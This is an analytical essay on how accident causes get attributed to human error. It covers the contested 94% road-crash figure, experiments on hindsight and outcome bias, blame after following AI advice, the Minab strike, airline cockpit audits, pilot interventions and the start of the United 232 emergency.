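Officials soon dropped the qualifications. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) collects examples. Elaine Chao, then the US transportation secretary, said on television in 2018 that human error causes 94% of accidents, and later used the figure to advocate for automated vehicles. Ohio's office for new transport technology wrote that automated vehicles would remove human error. NHTSA contradicted its own summary by stating on its web page on automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", which it called a "critical and tragic fact".

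Smith, a legal scholar, reports in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, his short guide to the sources, that several NHTSA officials told him they deliberately avoided any mention of causation.

People with no interest in automation also used the figure. A man in Maine cited it to state legislators in support of a bill, arguing that no data showed that vehicle safety inspections made roads safer. He contrasted the 94% with the 2% for mechanical failure, which came from researchers who had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

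In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, called on NHTSA to remove the statistic from its website. According to Vice, she argued that it leads people to believe nothing can be done about road deaths, and lets planners, vehicle manufacturers and others who share responsibility avoid blame. She objected to how people used the number, but Vice went further and called it "made up", which is wrong. NHTSA's researchers went to thousands of crashes and found that the last failure before a crash was usually the driver's.

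Green points out that Homendy's own agency seems to judge accidents in much the same way, citing an analysis of 27 of its investigations, 26 of which attributed the accident to a person. He also accuses NHTSA of inflating the driver's role to win a bigger budget and more power, but his only evidence is that it has an incentive to do so. The simpler explanation is that speakers leave out the phrase "last failure in the causal chain" because it is hard to fit into a speech.

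### How many crashes a machine would avoid

Arguing that people should be replaced because they cause most accidents is common in aviation too. When Uber planned a service of small electric air taxis, it treated pilot error as a reason to move eventually to fully autonomous flight. But the statistics come from systems that people were operating, so they don't measure the errors the machine itself would make. Smith considers the figures of over 90% a fine place to start discussing automated driving but a bad place to end.

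In 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, estimated how many crashes automated cars would avoid. They sorted the errors in NHTSA's crash survey by what an automated car would have to do better. In about 24% of crashes, the only errors were failures of sensing or perceiving, as when a driver was distracted or did not see a hazard in time. In another 10%, the driver was incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. If automated cars saw better than people and were never drunk or tired, as the researchers assumed, they would avoid about a third of the crashes.

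The other two-thirds included crashes in which drivers wrongly predicted what someone else would do, drove too fast for the conditions, or steered badly when trying to avoid a collision. Errors of planning and deciding, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of all the crashes. The institute argued that automated cars would avoid these crashes only if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

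A third is much lower than 94%, but it is not a measurement either. The estimate favors automation by assuming near-perfect perception and leaving out any new kinds of crash. It may also understate the benefit by not counting crashes avoided by obeying traffic law, since developers can program a car to keep to the speed limit. Whether the figure is a third or much higher depends mostly on how developers choose to program the cars. Records of human crashes cannot settle that, so the crash rates of driverless taxis are better evidence.

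Even so, the road surveys give the hazard view some solid support. Among the crashes that NHTSA's researchers attributed to drivers, the critical reason was going too fast for the conditions or for a curve in 13%, and falling asleep in 3%. In a further 20%, the driver failed to look, or looked and did not see. It is hard to describe a sleeping driver as adjusting to conditions that the designers did not foresee. Impairment is probably more common than the table suggests. The survey did not cover the six hours after midnight, and the list of critical reasons has no entry for alcohol, so a drunk driver who left the road on a curve might well be listed as having taken it too fast.

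The last failure before a crash is also a sensible place to intervene, whatever came before it. Congress ordered the survey largely to help with technologies such as lane departure warnings and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Engineers working on these need to know what goes wrong in the final seconds. Nearly all of the technologies that NHTSA lists in the 2008 report leave the driver in charge. Stability control, new tyres or a computer that drove more slowly might have saved the pickup driver in the rain, and her crash counts towards the 94% whichever of these would have worked.

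## Experiments on how people assign blame and credit after an accident

People who classify the causes of an accident already know how it ended. Psychologists have measured how much this knowledge affects judgement by giving people the same story with different endings. If judgements of the people in the story change with the ending, verdicts of "human error" partly reflect how bad the outcome was.

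### Hindsight

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports three experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was foreseeable. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. The outcome differed for each group, so three of the four read false information.

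Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Across all the events, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

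The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this as highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much less relevant. An investigator looking for the warning signs before a crash could easily let the outcome influence which facts seem relevant in the same way.

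In the second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. This is closest to an investigator's task of working out what an operator could have foreseen. Knowing the ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points, so telling students to ignore it barely helped.

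Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success (Chen and colleagues, 2021, with 890 people) and two failures. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect among 431 Brazilians. The other failure, from 2024, reports its result in almost the same words and also looked at depressive symptoms, so it may be the same study.

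In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. A bias of that size could change a close verdict, but it probably can't explain most findings of human error. The students in Fischhoff's experiments also had no expertise in the events and nobody to blame for them.

### Judging a decision by its result

People may criticise a decision that ended badly even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by giving 20 American undergraduates 15 medical cases with the odds stated. In one, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. His doctor went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, although 8% of patients die from it.

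The students rated the doctor's decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Across seven matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

Each student rated both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer, which would make the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

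Baron and Hershey accept that judging a decision by its result is often sensible. An outsider who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of a bad decision. Judging by results becomes a bias when the outsider already has all the relevant information, which is why they told participants the odds.

Experts also make the mistake of judging care partly by its outcome. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28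 when a permanent injury was made temporary.

This result bears more directly on accident statistics than the student experiments do, because the anaesthetists were judging their own kind of work, as peer reviewers do. It is evidence against the claim that investigators are too professional to be swayed by an outcome. But the anaesthetists relied on their personal sense of reasonable practice, and a board with written criteria, flight recorder data and a year to think might be less influenced by the outcome. Six of the 21 pairs also showed no significant effect, so the outcome evidently swayed judgments more in some cases than in others.

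### Credit after a good outcome

The same bias can also work in people's favor. If a doctor recommends the bypass operation to 100 patients like the one in the experiment, about 92 will live and think well of the decision, while the families of the eight who die may not, even though the decision was the same each time. A reckless decision can also earn praise. A pilot who takes a needless risk with a 1% chance of disaster will land safely 99 times in 100, and witnesses may attribute some of those landings to skill.

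The experimental evidence for undeserved credit is thinner than for undeserved blame. Baron and Hershey's cases all ended in success or failure, so the gap in ratings could come from credit for success or blame for failure. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, included versions with no outcome. In three of its four cases, the doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome than after a good one or none, so at least some of the gap comes from blame for bad outcomes. In the fourth case, which the researchers had designed to show excellent care, the outcome made no difference to the ratings. Outcomes may matter most when the quality of the work is debatable.

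None of these experiments asked people to divide credit for a success between an operator and a machine. But attribution bias, the tendency to credit or blame the nearest person more than the surrounding conditions, probably applies to successes as well as failures. The crew who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 became famous, although the outcome also depended on the aircraft's design and on nearby ferries. Collections of cases in which operators prevented harm should therefore be treated as skeptically as collections of operator errors.

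### When a person and a machine both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to divide blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver drove the car while a second monitored and could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

In one type of crash, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, and it made little difference whether that was the person or the machine. In the other type, the first driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. Both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the person more than the machine.

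| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short scenarios | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short scenarios | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of US adults | Mock newspaper articles | 2.6 |

In the first three studies, these scores combine ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death. In the first study, participants gave the driving machine a lower score when a person monitored it (57 points) than when another machine did (68 points), although it drove the same way in both cases.

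Awad and colleagues worry that juries will treat manufacturers too leniently in such crashes. The 2.6-point difference in the national sample is weak support for that, and a real jury would hear weeks of evidence. It is also unclear how blame should be divided. Many people think that only a person can deserve blame, and on that view it is not a mistake to give the person a larger share. But an investigator who reasons like these participants would record some failures of automation as failures of the people supervising it, which would make operators look worse and machines look better than they are.

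Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her main historical case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup water supply was useless because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded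 there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish objects to treating the operators' actions in isolation from the control panel, the managers and the regulator, though she does not deny that those actions made things worse. Her evidence comes from famous accidents that she chose because they fit, and from press coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators are blamed for the failures of machines. The car experiments give the idea some independent support, though less in the national sample than in the earlier samples.

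### Blame after advice from an AI

Many operators now work with a program that only gives advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects such advice in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024. Everyone read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed the recommendation or given the other dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

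| American adults' average rating | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave the non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the physician's rating by 0.42 points, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. Among the German doctors, it made a clear difference only when the physician had given the non-standard dose. German adults gave the physician more credit for AI support when the dose was standard.

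So following the machine can protect an operator from blame after something goes wrong, whereas departing from its advice may add to it. The differences are modest, and participants judged a written case in which the patient had already been harmed. Even so, an operator who expects to be judged this way has a reason to accept doubtful advice, which makes the operator a less useful check on the machine. Tacconelli and colleagues didn't ask participants how much they blamed the AI, so their experiment does not test whether the doctor served as its crumple zone.

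### Where an investigation stops

Investigators reach different verdicts partly because of bias, but also because they have to decide when to stop asking why. At Three Mile Island, an investigator who stops in the control room finds that operators turned off the pumps. One who goes further finds that the control panel gave them misleading information. One who goes further still finds that managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with the blocked pipe, and that the regulator had paid little attention to valve maintenance. All these findings are accurate. Dekker (2017) describes a new view of error in which the operators' mistake is the starting point for an investigation.

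Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators need a rule for when to stop looking, whether or not they write it down. They may stop when the evidence becomes scarce, or when they reach a cause their employer can fix. The 94% figure for road crashes came from a rule that ended the search at causes close to the crash.

Investigators also start with an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the models in eight investigation manuals. In all eight models, accidents result from chains of causes that combine, and the factors covered generally include people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues argue that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem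 to fix. An accident that arose from normal work, with nothing broken, would be hard to describe with such a model.

This argument is based on reading manuals, and it would be stronger if someone had teams with different manuals investigate the same accident and compared their reports. The manuals are also some evidence against the idea that investigators see only the operator's mistake, since they generally direct investigators' attention to the organisation as well.

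### When "human error" is the right answer

A biased investigator can still be right. The operators at Three Mile Island did turn off the pumps, and the presidential commission concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Mike Gray, a journalist who covered the accident, later said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. If so, the automatic system would have handled that disturbance better than the crew did, which supports the view that operators are a hazard, regardless of who deserves the blame. The finding was also useful because engineers need to know which mistake a misleading panel led to before they can redesign it. The commission's central recommendations included more attention to human factors engineering.

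In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists read 48 reports and agreed well beyond chance on whether human error was present. This suggests that they were responding to something in the reports, but it doesn't prove that their judgments were accurate, since people who all know the outcome may be biased in the same direction.

Investigators can also blame "the system" by reflex. Nearly every organisation has tight budgets, outdated procedures and tired staff, so an investigator who looks for such conditions after an accident will find them. To show that they contributed, the investigator also needs to know how often the same conditions exist without an accident. This denominator problem is no easier to solve for managers' decisions than for operators' actions.

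Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that major accidents have contradicted the safety theories of their day, at least until someone explained them in hindsight as fitting an existing theory. If researchers can make a theory fit every accident, they can't learn from accidents where the theory is wrong. This applies to the resilience view as much as to the hazard view. A commentary printed with the reprint of Fischhoff makes a similar point. Its author prefers studying the conditions of work to looking for errors, but warns that hindsight can distort both.

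One partial remedy is to ask some reviewers to judge the decisions before they learn the outcome, or to mix the case with similar ones that ended well. This would show how much the verdict depended on the outcome, though it would not settle where an investigation should stop.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. The blame is disputed, and most of the evidence is still secret. American forces were using Maven, an AI targeting system that Palantir supplies. It helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as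 Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

These accounts can be reconciled. "Over-reliance on AI" can be a criticism of the software, or it can equally mean that people trusted software that was working as designed. If the intelligence was out of date, the program may have processed it correctly and still helped to select a school. Palantir's statement could then be true, and a designer could still ask why the system accepted old information without a check.

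The pace of the strikes matters for judging whoever approved this one. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average, though reviewers may have had longer, because many people share such work and planners may have prepared targets long before. The pace is still a reason to find out how much time the reviewers had and what they saw before calling the strike an operator's error, even if a human made the final decision.

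It would also help to know who received the warnings and how the same process performed on the other targets. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

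## Observations of pilots and controllers on ordinary days

Accident files contain only the cases that went wrong, so researchers can't use them to tell how often crews make the same mistakes and land normally. There are also very few airline accidents to study. Holbrook and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at about 2 in 10 million. They cite an estimate that in a system about that safe, a new safety measure may take up to six years to visibly affect the accident figures. Researchers who think operators keep systems safe have therefore studied ordinary flights.

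The NASA team compares the missing data to a wartime problem. The Allies wanted to armour their bombers, but weight limits meant they could protect only a few places. A team plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that had returned. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the armour should go where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not made it home. The first idea had been to armour the areas with the most holes, even though aircraft hit there had survived. This was an example of survivorship bias, the error of studying only cases that came through a selection.

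Holbrook and colleagues argue that aviation is missing information about successful flights. The comparison with Wald's work on bombers is a useful warning about selection, but the missing information is of the opposite kind. Wald had data only on the bombers that returned, whereas accident investigators have data only on the flights that failed. A researcher who studied only successful flights would be making the mistake that Wald corrected. Safety researchers do have one advantage over Wald, who could not examine the lost bombers, because they can send someone to observe a normal flight.

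### An observer in the cockpit

In 1994 the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines began developing what became the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which a trained observer rides in the cockpit on a scheduled flight. They wanted to know whether pilots used their training in everyday flying. Pilots who fear for their jobs will give what *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) calls an "angel performance". The airline and the pilots' association therefore agree beforehand that the data will be confidential.

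Observers record threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. A threat comes from outside the crew and needs their attention, such as a thunderstorm, a faulty part or a dispatcher's mistake. An error is something the crew do, or fail to do, that departs from what they or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a condition that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin, such as approaching too fast or heading for the wrong runway. Observers also note whether the crew noticed each error and what they did about it. Observers get five days of training and make at least two practice observations. Analysts later check the coding, and the airline's experts compare it with the company's manuals.

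Merritt and Klinect summarise audits of 4,532 flights at 25 airlines between 2002 and 2006. They call a threat mismanaged if it led to a crew error, and an error mismanaged if it led to another error or to an undesired state.

| What observers recorded | How often | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 4.2 per flight | Crews mismanaged about 10% |
| Crew errors | About 3 per flight, with at least one on 80% of flights | Crews mismanaged about 25% |
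| Undesired aircraft states | On about a third of flights | About 30% of them began with a mismanaged threat |

Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of their errors. Since they mismanaged only 25%, at least a fifth of all errors got no response and did no harm. Many of these were probably trivial, and in other cases the crew may have been lucky.

Crews handled nine threats in ten without making an error, as one would expect if operators are a source of resilience. But most of the undesired states began with a crew error that no threat had prompted, and a designer who wants fewer people in cockpits could reasonably cite them.

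The method may also undercount good work. Holbrook and colleagues note that observers have detailed codes for errors but describe what a crew did well in free text, which is hard to analyse. An observer may see nothing to record when a pilot acts early enough to stop a threat from developing.

Audits of ordinary flights can improve safety without removing pilots from the cockpit. Continental Airlines ran the first full audit of this kind in 1996, then gave all its pilots a one-day course based on the results. The airline's safety director reported that a second audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches outside the airline's limits. There was no comparison airline, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

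### Malfunctions on one flight in five

The best-known finding from these audits comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together American regulators, airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots and researchers. The group compared data from 9,155 observed flights worldwide with accident and incident reports. Observers had recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of the normal flights. The group concluded that pilots regularly manage malfunctions and that the aviation system depends on them to do so.

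Most of the flights in the 20% were probably nowhere near an emergency. Merritt and Klinect's example of a malfunction is an inoperative thrust reverser, a device that helps an aircraft slow down after landing. Their category of aircraft threats also includes defects that the airline knew about before departure and was allowed to repair later. A crew has to take such a defect into account, perhaps by planning for a longer landing, but this is very different from rescuing the flight. Crews also sometimes manage these threats poorly, and in Merritt and Klinect's data, 13% of aircraft threats led to a crew error.

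Pilots deal with malfunctions mainly by following procedures and checklists. Engineers could most easily automate these cases, because somebody has already worked out what to do. The case for keeping a pilot is stronger when no checklist exists or when several failures happen together. In 2005, software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer that was known to be faulty. The aircraft's documentation had no specific instructions for the upset that followed, so the crew had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. The working group calls such cases rare, though people it interviewed worried that failures without a checklist were becoming more common as cockpit systems became more integrated.

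The group also found malfunctions in more than half of the 20 major incidents it reviewed, but in only 15% of the 26 accidents. So malfunctions were no more common in the accidents than on ordinary flights. Crews may handle malfunctions so well that they rarely lead to accidents, or most malfunctions may be harmless no matter who is flying. Twenty-six accidents are too few to decide between these explanations, especially since the group chose them for their relevance to automated flight systems.

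### The estimate of 157,000 interventions per accident

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a set of slides, combined the 20% with two other figures. Jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents, or one for about every 629,000 flights. He took human error to be involved in 80% of the accidents. That gives 310 accidents involving human error and 48.8 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction without an accident. Dividing one by the other gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error. The same calculation per accident is:

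0.2 × 629,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000

The NASA team's article for ALPA starts from the same figure of 629,000. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an opinion article by the president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, gives 266 million flights but keeps the results of nearly 49 million interventions and a ratio of 157,000. Those results fit the 244 million flights in the slides. With 266 million flights, a fifth would be about 53 million, and with 388 accidents the ratio would be about 171,000.

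The inputs to the ratio describe different groups of flights. The 20% comes from airlines that agreed to an audit, while the 80% is the top of a range for civil and military accidents. A figure lower than 80% would raise the ratio, because there would be fewer accidents to divide by. With the 45% that Shappell and colleagues found for American airline accidents, the ratio would be about 280,000.

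A bigger problem is that people have described the 20% in stronger terms as they repeated it. The working group counted flights on which observers noted a malfunction as a threat. In Holbrook's slides, pilots "intervene to manage" malfunctions on those flights. In the article for ALPA they "intervened to keep flights safe", and Aviation Week credits them with keeping flights safe nearly 49 million times. Holbrook calls the calculation "a thought experiment", but a reader could easily take the figure to mean 49 million averted accidents, which nobody has measured. Many flights with a malfunction would have ended safely even if the crew had done nothing about it.

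The ratio also compares all interventions with only those errors that ended in an accident. One can do the same calculation for the crews' mistakes. If crews put the aircraft into an undesired state on a third of flights, they do so on about 262,000 flights for each accident involving human error. The most common of these states is only a wrongly set system, so this figure does not show that pilots endanger flights more often than they protect them. But many of the malfunctions were minor too.

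Whether removing pilots would make flying safer depends on how many of their interventions avert an accident that a machine would have allowed. Per million flights, the estimate implies 200,000 interventions and about 1.3 accidents involving human error. An assumption that favors the machine is that removing the crew would end all of those accidents and that the machine would cause none of its own (e_m = 0 in the earlier accounting). Even then, crews would be safer if more than 1.3 of their 200,000 interventions, or about 1 in 157,000, averted an accident that the machine would have allowed. To do better than the crews, the machine would have to deal safely with more than 99.9994% of the malfunctions they now manage, and with an even larger share if it also caused accidents of its own.

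Pilots almost certainly meet this low threshold in today's airliners. The accidents and incidents that the working group reviewed include several in which the autopilot disconnected without a command from the crew, and without pilots nobody would then have been flying the aircraft. But no airline would simply remove the pilots from an existing aircraft, and one built to fly without them might carry out every existing checklist correctly and fail only in unusual cases. Whether those cases make up more than 1 in 157,000 is unknown, and cockpit observers cannot find out, because they never see the same malfunction on the same flight without a crew.

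### How often crews depart from the plan

Observers' reports and radar data both show that ordinary flights seldom go exactly as planned. In the audit data, crews completed only one flight in ten as they had originally entered it into the flight computer.

Holbrook and colleagues cite a similar figure from *Variables Influencing RNAV STAR Adherence*, by Stewart, Matthews and colleagues. Busy airports publish arrival routes that specify the points an aircraft should pass and its altitude at each. Of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4% fully followed the published path, meaning they stayed within a mile of the route's centreline and within 300 feet of the altitude limits.

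Holbrook and colleagues note that the reasons are unknown. A crew might have deviated sensibly to avoid a storm, or might have programmed the wrong route. *Objective Assessment Method for RNAV STAR Adherence*, an earlier study of 24 airports by Stewart and Matthews, found that the median share of arrivals that fully complied in 2016 was zero at Denver and less than a quarter even at Memphis, the best airport. Careless pilots are an unlikely explanation for such low compliance. Some aircraft missed the specified altitude by exact multiples of 1,000 feet, which suggests that controllers had assigned them a different one. The study also divided by all of an airport's arrivals, presumably including some that controllers had never put on a published arrival route, which would lower the figures.

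Stewart and Matthews also read 377 reports that pilots had filed about problems on these arrivals. Confusion over the autopilot or flight computer accounted for 35% of the altitude deviations, and controllers' instructions and changes to the route for 26%. So pilots' mistakes or confusing equipment explain some of the deviations. But pilots choose what to report, and they have little reason to report a harmless change that a controller requested. In the later study, Stewart and colleagues found that steep descents, altitude restrictions and merging routes had the most influence on whether aircraft kept to the specified altitudes, which suggests that the design of the routes contributes to the deviations.

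Landings are harder to interpret. Airlines set limits for a stable approach, and a crew outside them should normally break off the landing and go around for another attempt. Merritt and Klinect report that 5% of flights had an unstable approach and that only 5% of those crews went around. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found much the same, with 3% going around. Of the unstable approaches, 87% ended in a landing within all limits and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly too far along the runway. Of the few crews who did go around, 98% exceeded some other limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. The experienced crews who landed may have rightly judged that they could, or they may have taken a bad risk that usually ends safely. A few hundred safe landings can't show which, because a bad risk of this kind may end safely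 thousands of times in a row.

The audits give reason to doubt the claim, which Holbrook and colleagues treat as settled, that good outcomes come from people's sensible adjustments and not from following rules. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flights with more deliberate rule-breaking also had more mismanaged threats and errors, although they met about the same number of threats. This is only a correlation, and a weak crew might both break rules and handle threats badly. But if most rule-breaking were skilled adaptation, one would expect the opposite pattern.

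Other audit data fit the resilience view better. The working group analysed more than 2,200 accounts, written by observers, of flights on which crews had used automation either very well or badly. Crews who made all the required checks could still be confused about what the autopilot was doing. Those who avoided confusion thought ahead to what it would do next, and discussed this in more depth than the procedures required.

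American Airlines has tried to record such behaviour directly. According to *Trailblazers into Safety-II*, it set up a Learning and Improvement Team in 2018, at first recruiting people who had already worked as audit observers. The team sorts what crews do into learning, planning, adapting and coordinating, with specific entries such as sharing out tasks or asking someone outside the cockpit for help. American Airlines (2021) reported that the team had observed 96 flights by February 2021. These observations can show how often crews adapt, but not how many flights would have come to harm if they had not.

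### Interviews and flight recorders

For its 2019 study, the NASA team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event. Some described helping others. For example, pilots who had hit a bird announced it on the shared radio frequency, which didn't help their own flight but warned the crew behind them and the controllers. An audit of a single cockpit could miss most of the benefit of such a call.

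The team also questioned 12 tower controllers, who had 33 years of experience on average. Ten said they showed resilient performance at least once in every stint at their position, and a shift includes several stints. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified. These answers are weak evidence of frequency because the sample is tiny and the controllers had just sat through a presentation on resilience. Hearing that good controllers adapt probably made them less willing to say that they don't.

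All of the controllers had filed incident reports, but none had focused on what they did well, because adapting was "what they get paid to do". The forms don't encourage it either. NASA's own reporting system had 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for what a controller did in response. A lack of reported recoveries is therefore poor evidence that recoveries are rare.

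The NASA team used flight recorder data, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory or modesty. They took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent and 500 that were not. They trained a neural network to recognise the conditions that tend to come before excess speed at that height, then searched the second group for moments when the predicted risk rose and fell again. In one example, the target speed set in the cockpit was unusually high. After someone reset it, the nose came up slightly, the aircraft slowed and the predicted risk dropped sharply.

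Holbrook and colleagues treat this as a pre-emptive action by the pilots. It may have been, but the recorder does not store the crew's reasons, and the crew had presumably also chosen the high speed, perhaps at a controller's request. If so, they recovered from a disturbance they had helped to create. The method is still promising because it compares each flight with others in a similar state. By counting the high-risk moments and recording how each one ended, researchers could estimate how often crews recover, which the interviews and the 157,000 figure can't provide. The team describes two examples but gives no such count.

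This work was still at an early stage around the start of 2026. Aviation Week describes a project by NASA and Embry-Riddle in which crews fly simulator sessions with heavy traffic, diversions and shifting winds, then watch the recordings and explain what they were doing. The researchers are using speech recognition and language analysis to pick out moments when crews anticipated a problem or coordinated a response. They are also developing a language model to search accident reports for resilient performance, though these reports again cover only flights that went wrong. The article says that American and Southwest Airlines collect data on positive performance and that the directors of both programmes have seen results, but it gives no figures. The simulator sessions could produce figures, since researchers can give many crews the same disturbance and count how many fail to deal with it.

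## Two celebrated saves: Sioux City in 1989 and the Hudson River in 2009

People who want to keep pilots in airliners often point to two emergencies. In 1989, a United Airlines crew with no working flight controls steered a DC-10 to the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. In 2009, a US Airways crew landed an Airbus on the Hudson River after geese had disabled both engines. Both were saves because the outcomes were much better than anyone had reason to expect. They are also better evidence than most stories of heroic landings, which leave out how another crew or a computer might have done. Investigators put other pilots through both emergencies in simulators, and engineers worked out how well a computer could have dealt with them.

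### A DC-10 without flight controls

United 232, a DC-10 with one engine under each wing and a third in the tail, left Denver on 19 July 1989 with 296 people on board. According to the NTSB's official accident report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), a titanium disk in the tail engine broke apart a little over an hour into the flight. Fragments cut the pipes of two of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems. The third failed because its pumps were attached to the engine and parts of them broke off. A DC-10 needs hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces on its wings and tail, and within about a minute those surfaces had stopped responding.

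The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive the loss of one or two. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator thought losing all three was too unlikely to need a procedure, so the crew had none.

The aircraft went into a descending right turn, and the copilot told the captain, Al Haynes, that he could not control it. Haynes reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on, the crew steered with the two remaining engines. Extra thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other, and the aircraft then banks and turns that way. More thrust on both sides makes it climb, and less makes it descend.

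Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor travelling in first class, offered to help, and Haynes gave him the throttles. The aircraft tended to turn right, so Fitch had to set the two engines differently, working one throttle with each hand. Haynes and the copilot kept moving the ordinary controls, although the flight recorder shows that the control surfaces were no longer moving under power.

The aircraft also rose and sank in a slow cycle of about a minute, called a phugoid. An aircraft that is flying too slowly loses lift and descends, which makes it speed up, gain lift and climb until it is too slow again. Pilots normally stop this with the elevators on the tail, without noticing it. Fitch had to do it by adding or cutting power at the right moments, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

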